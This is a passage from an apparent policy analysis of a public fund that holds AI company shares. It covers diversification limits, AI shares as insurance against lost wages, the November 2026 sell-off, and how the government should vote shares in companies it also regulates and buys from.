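| 25% | 8.8% | 21% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 17% | 6.3% |
| 0% | 7.0% | 15% | 5.9% |

A fund that pays out 5% a year would keep its purchasing power with any of these mixes except the first. Growth is highest with about 28% in AI. But the best proportion depends heavily on the future return on AI shares, which nobody knows. It would be about 84% if they returned 25% a year, and zero if they returned 7%.

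Investors who held back from AI have missed gains. The head of Canada's national pension fund said in May that the fund was "knowingly underweight" AI in its American shares, while the largest technology companies kept pushing indexes to new records, according to JBizNews' *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising* (2026). In *Market Concentration and the Case for Deliberate Exposure* (2026), the investment consultancy Meketa argues against capping large companies in an index because caps increase trading and can leave investors with less of the few companies that create most long-term wealth. That is a good reason for an investor with thousands of companies to keep the winners, but a weaker reason for a fund to own only today's leading AI developers, because the next big winner may be a company it doesn't own.

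### AI shares as insurance against lower wages

The best argument for keeping AI shares is that they might rise when wages fall. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes ten years from now. In one, AI replaces many jobs and the developers become very profitable. In the other, AI disappoints and people keep their jobs. The table compares a fund that holds only AI shares with a mixed fund, each paying out 5% of its value a year.

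| Per person | AI replaces many jobs | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wages | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Value of the AI fund | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of the mixed fund | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Wages plus AI fund payment | $33,000 | $50,500 |
| Wages plus mixed fund payment | $32,000 | $51,500 |

Both funds are worth $35,000 on average. The AI fund is more useful because it pays $1,000 more when people are poor and $1,000 less when they are better off. However, $1,000 replaces only a twentieth of the lost wages, so a fund would have to be far larger to insure a whole salary.

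Private investors may already be buying AI shares to hedge against losses from AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote from a Federal Reserve economist's outline, models a sudden AI breakthrough. In the model, the breakthrough raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes a quarter less. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. If the chance of a breakthrough is 1% a year, investors pay 26.5 times yearly dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the two multiples are almost the same.

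Holding AI shares as insurance therefore has a cost, even for a fund that received them free. In the 1% case, the fund could sell its AI shares and buy shares in other companies that pay about twice as much in dividends. Households can't insure themselves fully, because founders and early investors own much of the AI industry and some of the companies that will displace workers don't exist yet. A public fund with shares in private developers could help with the first problem but not the second.

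Taxes could provide similar protection without the fund taking any risk in advance. Chen considers a much larger breakthrough that multiplies output by ten but cuts the household's share by 95%. Without help, the household's consumption halves. With a 30% tax on AI owners' consumption, the household consumes 3.5 times as much as before, even if 27% of the tax money is wasted. This works only if the government can still tax people who have become enormously rich. It may not be able to, which is one reason for the fund to own shares beforehand.

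### Whether developers would get the profits

Some evidence suggests that companies which benefit from AI hire fewer people. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the share prices of 1,784 American companies followed growth in the use of AI agents, using data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. The decline came mostly from jobs below senior level.

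However, advertised wages did not fall, and fewer postings at some companies need not mean lower pay across the economy. The companies in the study also come from many industries, and some of them gain by using AI. A fund that owned only AI developers would miss those gains.

If AI shares work as insurance, investors should accept lower average returns on them, much as people pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found higher returns instead. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the shares that rose most with AI use beat those that rose least by about 0.6 percentage points a week, or 0.34 points excluding the weeks when leading developers released new models. This is only weak evidence against the insurance theory, because investors were becoming more optimistic about AI throughout the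 period, and two good years for AI shares can't show how they would perform if AI made most people poorer.

Several other groups could take the profits:

- **Chip and hardware makers.** If AI software becomes cheap while chips remain scarce, most of the profit may go to the companies that make the chips.
- **Companies that use AI.** Borri and colleagues found that retail, not technology, was the industry whose shares rose most with AI use.
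- **People who build AI.** *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) treats AI as something that workers produce. In some versions of its model, sharing the gains so that nobody loses requires a tax on those workers as well as on profits.
- **Customers.** If businesses can switch to cheap foreign models or free ones such as China's DeepSeek, competition may push the developers' profits close to zero.

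If AI replaces many jobs but competition leaves the AI fund worth only $10,000 a person, the fund pays each person $500 in the year when people most need the money. The mixed fund would pay $1,500 more. When jobs disappear, the AI fund pays more on average only if developers keep the profits in more than 60% of those cases.

The assumption that people keep their jobs if AI disappoints may also be too optimistic. The Congressional Research Service reports concerns that slower returns on AI investment could increase the risk of a recession. Workers would then lose income while the AI fund lost value. The insurance argument therefore supports keeping some AI shares, including shares in chip makers and companies that use AI as well as developers, but not keeping the whole fund in AI.

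A government could also divide these aims among separate funds. *Lead, Own, Share* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025) considers adapting three kinds of sovereign wealth fund to hold computing infrastructure, companies in the AI supply chain and shares in leading AI labs. A strategic fund buys assets that serve national policy, so it could sensibly own data centers or chip factories even if they earned modest returns. A savings fund invests for future generations and could hold AI shares alongside many others. A stabilization fund supports the budget in bad years, so it should hold mostly cash and safe bonds. If it held AI shares, an AI crash could empty it just as tax revenue fell.

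### Stock indexes that already depend on AI

A fund can't spread its money simply by buying the American stock market. Eight technology companies (Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta and Micron) make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service. A fund that sold $100 billion of OpenAI and Anthropic shares and bought the index would put more than $40 billion into these eight companies.

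A global index reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. American shares make up about 64% of one widely used global index, according to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, so the same eight companies would still be roughly a quarter of the fund's shares. Some large investors deliberately hold a smaller proportion of American shares than that. The People's Pension in Britain has cut them from 53% of its main global share portfolio to 49% since the end of last year.

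In a survey by the investment manager Invesco, the proportion of sovereign funds planning to reduce listed shares this year was 17 percentage points higher than the proportion planning to add more, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *What happens when the world's biggest investors stop trusting passive equities*. Many want more infrastructure and private loans instead, but these can also expose a fund to AI, because AI developers need power plants, buildings and loans for their data centers. Britain's pensions regulator has warned that funds may have hidden AI exposure in energy, property, infrastructure and finance, and wants trustees to test the whole portfolio, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026).

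### The November 2026 share fall

On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%, according to CNA's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. Investors worried that expensive borrowing would slow data center construction, and the Democrats' election victories two days earlier raised the possibility that governments would pause some projects.

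Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned unexpectedly. By 20 November the company's shares had lost 47.5% from their October record, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*. They rose 31% after the board decided on 23 November to bring Huang back, but ended the month about 36% below the record. A fund can lose much of a holding's value because one person leaves, even if demand for AI hasn't changed.

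Norway's oil fund owned about 326 million Nvidia shares at the end of June, HotNews.ro reports. If it kept them all, their value fell by about $37 billion between Nvidia's record high in October and 20 November, or roughly 1.5% of the whole fund. The Swiss central bank, with more than 65 million shares, would have lost at least $7 billion. CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, had 46 million shares in June and would have lost about $5 billion. These are paper losses, and each investor may have traded since June.

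The Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies public pensions, has estimated how much American state and local pension funds have in AI. Its *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) examined the shareholdings disclosed by 23 of the 25 largest funds. Fifty-one listed AI-related companies made up 8.6% of these funds' assets. Disclosures omit many shares that outside managers hold, so the institute put the total at 8–10%, or $513–642 billion. It later raised this to 9–11%, or $578–707 billion, using figures for the end of June.

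If all these AI shares fell by half, the pension funds would lose about 5% of their assets, while a fund with only AI shares would lose half. Taxpayers may have to cover the pension funds' shortfalls, but the funds could keep paying retirees.

### Limits for a fund that starts with only AI shares

The table applies different limits to a $100 billion fund that starts with shares in five AI developers, worth $40, $25, $15, $12 and $8 billion. It assumes that the other assets the fund buys keep their value and that the fund doesn't trade again after AI shares halve or double in price.

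| Rule | AI shares left ($ billion) | Fund if AI shares halve ($ billion) | Fund if AI shares double ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| At most 10% of the fund in one company, with the proceeds outside AI | 48 | 76 | 148 |
| The same cap, with the proceeds in other AI companies | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| At most 25% of the fund in AI | 25 | 87.5 | 125 |
| Sales of $15 billion a year for five years, after the second year | 70 | 65 | 170 |
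| Keep at least half of the original shares and sell the rest | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| No new money for failing companies | 100 | 50 | 200 |

A cap on the fund's holding in each company limits the damage if one chief executive leaves or one product fails, but it doesn't protect the fund from a fall in the whole industry. Universal Asset Owners' *CalPERS' AI Exposure Shift Raises a Larger Question for Long-Duration Allocators* (2026) reports that CalPERS reduced its combined position in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta early in 2026 but put money into other chip companies such as Micron and Intel. Norway's ownership cap and the US limits on foundations restrict how much of a company an owner may hold, so they would not force this fund to diversify either.

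A cap on AI holdings deals with the main danger, but someone has to decide which companies count. Randazzo reports in *The Many Ways AI Will Reshape Pensions* that staff at a $94 billion pension fund in Los Angeles County classified all its holdings and put its AI exposure between 8% and 19%. Under a 10% cap, the fund could be within the limit or at almost twice the limit, depending on the definition. A narrow definition also misses companies such as GE Vernova, which helps supply data centers with power and whose shares fell 7.5% on 5 November. A fund should therefore publish its list of AI companies and let an independent body review it.

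The cap also needs some flexibility. If a $100 billion fund has $25 billion in AI shares and those shares double, AI becomes 40% of the fund, and a strict 25% cap would force it to sell almost $19 billion at once. A 25% target that let AI rise to 35% for a year or two would avoid some hurried sales.

Selling shares on a schedule is the most practical way to reach such a target. In May the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala sold part of its stake in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The price fell almost 7% during the sale before partly recovering, according to Market Briefs, and Mubadala still holds about 73% of the company. Smaller scheduled sales should avoid most of a drop like this, but they leave the fund exposed for longer. A $7 trillion fund like the one Sanders proposes would have to sell $5.25 trillion of AI shares to reach 25%, or $525 billion a year for ten years. In the first year, $313 billion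 of the proceeds would go to filling the cash gap for its payouts. If Americans bought most of the shares, the risk would stay in the country but move from the fund to their own savings.

A minimum holding lets a fund keep some votes and some insurance against job loss. The law should set it as a number of shares, not a percentage of the fund. Suppose a $100 billion fund must always keep 20% in AI. If its AI shares halve in value, they are worth $10 billion in a $90 billion fund, and the fund has to buy another $8 billion of them. A minimum number of shares would not force the fund to buy more, although it would still have to keep those shares if a company were collapsing.

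A ban on new money for failing companies stops politicians from using the fund for bailouts, which the Sanders bill also tries to prevent, and limits the loss to what the fund already owns. It does not diversify the fund, and lawmakers would have to define failure carefully. A ban on investing in unprofitable companies would be too broad, because it would cover OpenAI, which loses billions of dollars a year while investors compete to buy its shares. A better rule would let the fund buy new shares only if private investors were buying most of the same issue at the same price.

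## Who votes the shares when the owner also regulates, buys from or depends on the company

However much of its wealth a public fund keeps in AI companies, someone has to decide how it votes. A private investor can usually vote for whatever raises the value of its shares. A government has other business with the same companies, and its interests can conflict in five ways:

- It owns part of a company whose products it must also regulate.
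- It owns part of a company that wants to sell it software.
- It owns parts of several companies that ought to compete with one another.
- Citizens receive payments that shrink when a safety rule makes AI companies less profitable.
- The fund's value depends on founders, trustees or a company charter that the fund cannot change.

Fixing one conflict can make another worse. If the fund gives up its votes, for example, officials can't use them to favor a company, but the fund also can't stop founders from rewriting the charter.

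### What a safety rule would cost each citizen

Suppose a new safety rule cuts the value of every AI company by 10%. The table shows the effect on funds of different sizes that pay out 5% of their value each year to 340 million Americans.

| Fund | Value of AI shares ($ billion) | Loss ($ billion) | Fall in yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in the Sanders bill | 7,000 | 700 | $103 |
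| The same fund with only a quarter of its wealth in AI | 1,750 | 175 | $26 |
| 5% of the same companies | 700 | 70 | $10 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone, at its spring valuation | 42.6 | 4.3 | $0.63 |

Opponents of the rule could tell a family of four that it would cost them $412 a year under the Sanders plan, but they could hardly campaign over 63 cents. The rule might still be well worth $103 a person if it prevented a disaster, but people would see the smaller check and might never know about the disaster. Basing payouts on a five-year average would soften the effect by spreading the drop over five years, so each person's check would fall by roughly $21 a year.

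Even if the government owns no shares in a profitable company, it loses money when regulation reduces the company's profits, because it taxes those profits at 21%. A 5% stake adds a claim on about another 4% of pre-tax profit, while a 50% stake adds almost 40%. The small stake therefore changes the government's financial interest only slightly, although it matters more for a developer that has a high share price and no taxable profit.

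### Donated shares as insurance against regulation

In Prospect, Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI wants protection from regulation and writes that Sam Altman may consider 5% of the company a bargain price for that protection. Zuckerman draws a parallel with Norway, which is proud of its environmental record but still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic.

The parallel with Norway's oil fund is limited because the fund owns no Norwegian companies. The state's interest in drilling comes from taxes, jobs and its separate stake in Equinor, so a government that relied on AI taxes could become just as protective of the AI industry. Norway's suspension of the fund's ethics rules is a better example because it shows that even stakes of about 1% can influence policy.

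If a safety rule would cut OpenAI's value by 10%, giving away 5% to prevent it makes financial sense only if the gift lowers the chance of the rule by about 50 percentage points. But if the owners fear a law like the Sanders bill, which would take half their shares, the gift has to lower the chance of that law by only about 10 points. Companies that had already given the public a stake could argue that a compulsory transfer was unnecessary.

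The donors also could not enforce the bargain. No contract can bind Congress to regulate lightly, and a later administration could keep the shares and pass strict rules anyway. Agencies might regulate OpenAI more aggressively because public ownership raises expectations of accountability, according to *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026).

OpenAI reportedly wants other leading developers to give 5% too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). If they did, the government would have less reason to favor OpenAI over Google or Anthropic, but more reason to protect all the donors from newcomers. Nobody has shown that Altman is trying to avoid regulation, but the suspicion is reasonable. The donors could weaken it by giving their shares to a diversified fund that must sell them on a fixed schedule.

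### How governments treat companies they own

The best evidence on enforcement comes from American pollution and drinking water rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do similar work. It used federal records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18%), and from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities (89%). It adjusted for differences such as a facility's size, its past violations and local poverty.

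Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be serious violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and 29% more violations of testing and reporting rules. Among power plants and hospitals that broke the rules, public ones were about 20% less likely to receive a fine.

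Konisky and Teodoro offer several reasons why regulation may work less well on public bodies than on private companies. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager may need politicians to approve a price increase. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect. Public bodies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

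Other results were weaker. Public power plants and hospitals were only 1% less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal action. Both differences could be due to chance. When the comparison included every large source of air pollution, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. Konisky also warns against treating the study as a simple argument for privatization. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that he suggested stronger incentives and more help for public bodies could work too.

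An AI developer with a public shareholder would still have private owners and competitors, so it would probably behave more like any other company than like a city water utility. But regulators' reluctance to fine public utilities could still carry over to the developer. If the government owns half of a developer and fines it $1 billion, the public fund bears about $500 million of the loss. The regulator would have to double the fine to cost the private owners as much as if they owned the whole company.

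European telephone markets offer a closer comparison, because governments there owned shares in former monopolies that had to compete with newcomers. Regulators set the fees that newcomers paid to connect to the former monopoly's network. Those fees tended to be higher where the state owned more of the former monopoly, but this link was weaker where the regulator was more independent.

Companies can also get favorable rules without a public shareholder. Faccio and Zingales found that mobile phone operators with more political connections could bend rules in their favor and restrict competition. Keeping the government from owning shares in AI companies would therefore remove one source of favoritism but leave lobbying, donations and personal ties.

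### The government as customer

A government that owns shares in a supplier gets back part of what it pays. If OpenAI earns a $200 million profit on a $1 billion federal contract, a 5% owner's share of that profit is $10 million, or 1% of the contract price. That should rarely decide which company wins. But if investors take the contract as a sign of much more government business and add $10 billion to OpenAI's value, the stake gains $500 million. The prospect of that gain could influence the contract decisions of an administration that likes to announce investment gains.

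The US government took on several roles in its deal with the rare-earths company MP Materials. According to Iqbal, the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred shares, received a warrant, lent the company $150 million, guaranteed a minimum price for ten years and promised to support purchases of its magnets. The price guarantee makes the Pentagon's shares more valuable. A gain on the shares therefore does not show that taxpayers got a good deal, since they may have paid for the gain through the guarantee.

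WinBuzzer reports that a White House directive of June 2026 told agencies to adopt advanced models from several vendors more quickly for national security work. Buying from several companies limits favoritism, but officials could still steer the largest contracts to a company in which the government holds shares. An outside auditor could compare the bids and publish the result, but not for secret contracts, through which the government is likely to buy some of its most powerful AI.

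### One owner of several rivals

Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and earns $2 billion more, while its competitors earn $3 billion less. Customers and OpenAI's other investors benefit, but a fund that owns half of every developer loses $500 million.

Economists have studied airlines to test whether such common ownership raises prices, because large investment firms often own shares in several of them. In a 2014 paper, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu compared changes in fares on individual routes with changes in how far the competing airlines shared owners. Tecu (2021) recalls that they found common ownership was likely raising ticket prices.

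Critics doubt that common ownership caused the price increases. *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022) finds a much weaker link under other reasonable assumptions about how much control investors have and who controls an airline in bankruptcy. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu argue in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"* (2022) that gaps in the data distorted the test used against them. After correcting for this, they still find that changes in ownership predict changes in fares.

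An owner's other holdings may also matter. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) found that fares rose as airlines shared more owners with each other, but fell as they shared more owners with companies in other industries. An investor with shares across the economy also owns businesses that buy plane tickets, so higher fares cost it money. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which run huge index funds, was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other investors was associated with higher fares.

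If this pattern holds for AI, a fund like Norway's is fairly harmless, because it owns shares in thousands of companies that pay for AI. The Sanders fund would own shares only in AI companies. The evidence on airlines is too disputed to predict how much prices would rise, but the Sanders fund would hold much larger stakes than the investors in those studies and, unlike them, could fill half of each board.

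The Sanders bill forbids its commission to vote in any way that coordinates competing companies or "has the effect of coordinating" them. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, since the representatives on every board would have the same goals. It also overstates the law by claiming that common ownership is generally illegal. The law it cites, section 8 of the Clayton Act, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors, but investors may usually own shares in both.

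The ban on coordination could also prevent one of the best uses of the public's votes. A developer that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A shareholder with half the votes in every developer could press them all to wait, so that none would lose business by being careful. But this would coordinate how the companies compete, which the bill appears to forbid. A safety law that applied to every developer would achieve the same delay without having one shareholder manage the industry.

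### Whether public votes would improve companies

Private shareholders don't bear most of the harm that a company does to other people. Suppose a product would earn $10 billion and cause $12 billion of harm to the public. Private shareholders would profit from its release. If the public owns half the company, the public gains $5 billion and suffers $12 billion of harm, so a fund that counts both will vote against the release. A fund that counts only its investment return will vote for it, even though the fund belongs to the public. The fund's legal goals therefore matter at least as much as its votes.

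Directors can also act sooner than legislators. They may learn about a product months before its release, while Congress may need years to pass a law about it. This is an argument for the board seats in the Sanders bill.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue more broadly in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that ownership could give the public a say in how a few companies are changing work and public debate. They criticize the Trump administration for taking shares with little public discussion, but point out that public bodies own part or all of companies such as Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, which they believe has helped keep jobs at home.

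The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and has seats on its supervisory board, yet the company cheated on diesel emissions tests for years. Public directors may protect local jobs well and still miss, or fail to ask about, harm the company does to other people.

American Action Forum expects things to get worse if the government votes its shares. Companies could use the government's representative to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Suppliers might choose partners for their relationship with the White House instead of the quality of their products. Private directors might change their votes for fear of retribution, which would give the government more influence than its shares alone would.

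The record of existing sovereign funds is only partly reassuring. Rose (2019), in *The Political and Governance Risks of Sovereign Wealth*, concludes that the funds have generally been benign investors abroad but that serious risks remain at home, citing the abuses at Malaysia's 1MDB fund among his examples. An American AI fund would invest at home, in companies its owner also regulates. Rose also warns that studies of sovereign funds may cover thousands of investments but only a few large investors, so one fund's habits can look like a general pattern.

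Americans had a similar debate in the 1930s, when the government expected Social Security to build up a large reserve. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported the program, feared that investing the reserve in private companies would give Washington too much power over business. Congress allowed the reserve to hold only government debt. The Hoover Institution notes that many New Deal supporters shared Vandenberg's worry, and that even a passive public shareholder has to vote, so politicians will always face pressure to use those votes for other purposes.

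Safety laws seem a better tool than shareholder votes for most decisions. They also apply to companies the fund has no shares in, and courts can review them. Votes are more useful for matters that the law usually leaves to shareholders, such as whether a company may abolish its safety committee.

### When the fund cannot change the company's rules

A fund cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or Elon Musk at SpaceX, and it cannot replace the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's board. Companies can also change their rules after investors buy in, as OpenAI did when it removed its profit caps. A fund can respond in four ways.

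| Response | Founder control | Mission trust | Dilution | Changed charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to veto listed decisions | Limits the founders | Can weaken the trust if the list is too broad | Can block new classes of shares | Strong protection |
| Anti-dilution terms | Little help | Little help | Keep the fund's percentage, usually at a cost | Little help |
| Right to sell back its shares | Lets the fund leave | Can discourage safety decisions | Little help | Useful if the company can pay |
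| Accepting a purely financial claim | Fund bears the risk | Fund bears the risk | Fund bears the risk | Fund bears the risk |

A veto requires little from the fund and protects against the worst surprises. The US government required a golden share, which carries special veto powers, when Nippon Steel took over US Steel. An AI fund could ask for a veto over changes to a developer's mission, like the one the OpenAI Foundation already has. It should not ask for a veto over a safety trust's decisions, because a government worried about its payouts could then stop the trust from doing its job. The fund has to negotiate these rights while the company still needs its money or goodwill.

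Anti-dilution terms often give an investor the right to buy part of each new share issue, but the investor has to pay for those shares. If OpenAI sold shares to raise the $85 billion it expects to use up this year and next, a fund would have to spend $4.25 billion to keep a 5% stake. At the spring valuation, that is about as much as the fund would pay citizens in two years. Giving the fund free shares would shift the cost to the other owners, as the Sanders bill does. A fund that mainly wants income can accept a smaller percentage when a company sells new shares at a fair price.

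A right to sell the shares back to the company may be weaker than it sounds, because a company that loses tens of billions of dollars a year could not easily find $42.6 billion to buy out a 5% owner. A charter change that alarms an investor may also alarm the company's lenders. The contract should let the fund use the right only when the company weakens its mission or its safety bodies. If the fund could demand its money whenever the company gave up profit for safety, directors would have a new reason to release a risky model.

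A fund that buys shares can instead ask for a lower price. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the founders or trustees will make a decision that cuts the company's value by 30%, the shares are worth about 6% less to it. It can then limit the holding to a small part of its wealth and leave control to others. This suits a fund that exists only to save, but it would not suit Sanders, who wants the votes more than the money.

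### Comparing the remedies

None of the usual remedies deals with all five conflicts.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Political votes and coordination among rivals | The fund cannot oppose a bad charter change |
| Voting in proportion to other holders | The same, and the fund can keep its vote for exceptions | Founders and other large holders gain influence |
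| Independent trustees | Pressure from officials who regulate or buy from the company | Trustees who must maximize returns may oppose safety measures |
| Published votes | Hidden favoritism in voting | Private pressure stays hidden, and rivals can read the fund's plans |
| Separate agencies for owning and regulating | The regulator's own interest in the share price | Citizens' payments still fall when a rule reduces profits |
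| Citizen voting | Politicians' control of the shares | Voters may put their payments ahead of safety |

Non-voting shares still affect who controls a company. Suppose a founder owns 30 of a company's 100 shares and the Treasury receives 100 new ones. If the Treasury votes, the founder has 15% of the votes. If the Treasury's shares carry no votes, the founder keeps 30% while bearing only 15% of any loss. The effect is the same if the Treasury votes in proportion to the other holders, but it can then vote freely on a few matters, such as a change of mission.

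The government's promise at Intel to vote with the board is less neutral than voting in proportion to the other shareholders. Suppose the government holds 9% of the votes and the other shareholders reject a director by 52% to 48%. With the government's support, the director wins with almost 53% of all votes. If the government voted in proportion, the director would lose. A public fund that wants to stay out of a company's affairs should therefore vote in proportion rather than with the board.

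Canada's national pension fund is a good model for independent trustees. An independent process selects its directors, and they, not politicians, appoint the managers and set the investment policy. Changing the law behind the fund takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. An American version would be weaker because the president could probably fire the trustees if they were federal officials. Congress could give the voting rights to a nonprofit corporation instead, but if the government chose its board, a court might treat it as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did with the passenger railroad Amtrak in 1995.

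The Sanders bill requires published votes, which would let journalists check whether the fund treated a president's friends and critics alike. Published votes would not reveal a phone call to a chief executive, so the fund should also publish its meetings with companies and its reasons for voting. Some of this information could help rival companies guess each other's plans, so the fund could delay publishing those parts.

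Separating owners from regulators has the best evidence, which comes from European telephone companies. The Sanders bill instead places the commission inside the Treasury, which reviews foreign investments in AI companies, and requires the commission to consult the labor secretary, who enforces workplace laws. A better law would put the fund outside both departments and forbid it from discussing pending rules or contracts with them. Iqbal recommends settling such procedures before the state invests, along with who may sell the shares and which commitments survive an election.

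Citizens could also vote the shares themselves. Most wouldn't have time to study every director and pay plan at every AI company, so a fund might ask them about only a few major questions or choose a panel of citizens by lot. Neither method would let a president decide the outcome alone. But developers could campaign through products that voters use every day, and voters considering whether to delay a model would know that a delay could reduce their own payments from the fund. A panel would have more time to hear evidence, but its members would have the same financial interest as other citizens.

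In the conflict over citizens' payments, the size of the AI holding matters more than who votes the shares. If the Sanders fund kept only a quarter of its wealth in AI, the safety rule in the earlier example would cost each person $26 a year instead of $103. A fund could also keep votes with less money at risk, for example through a golden share, which carries vetoes but almost no claim on profit. The public could then block a dangerous change without losing much income when the share price fell.
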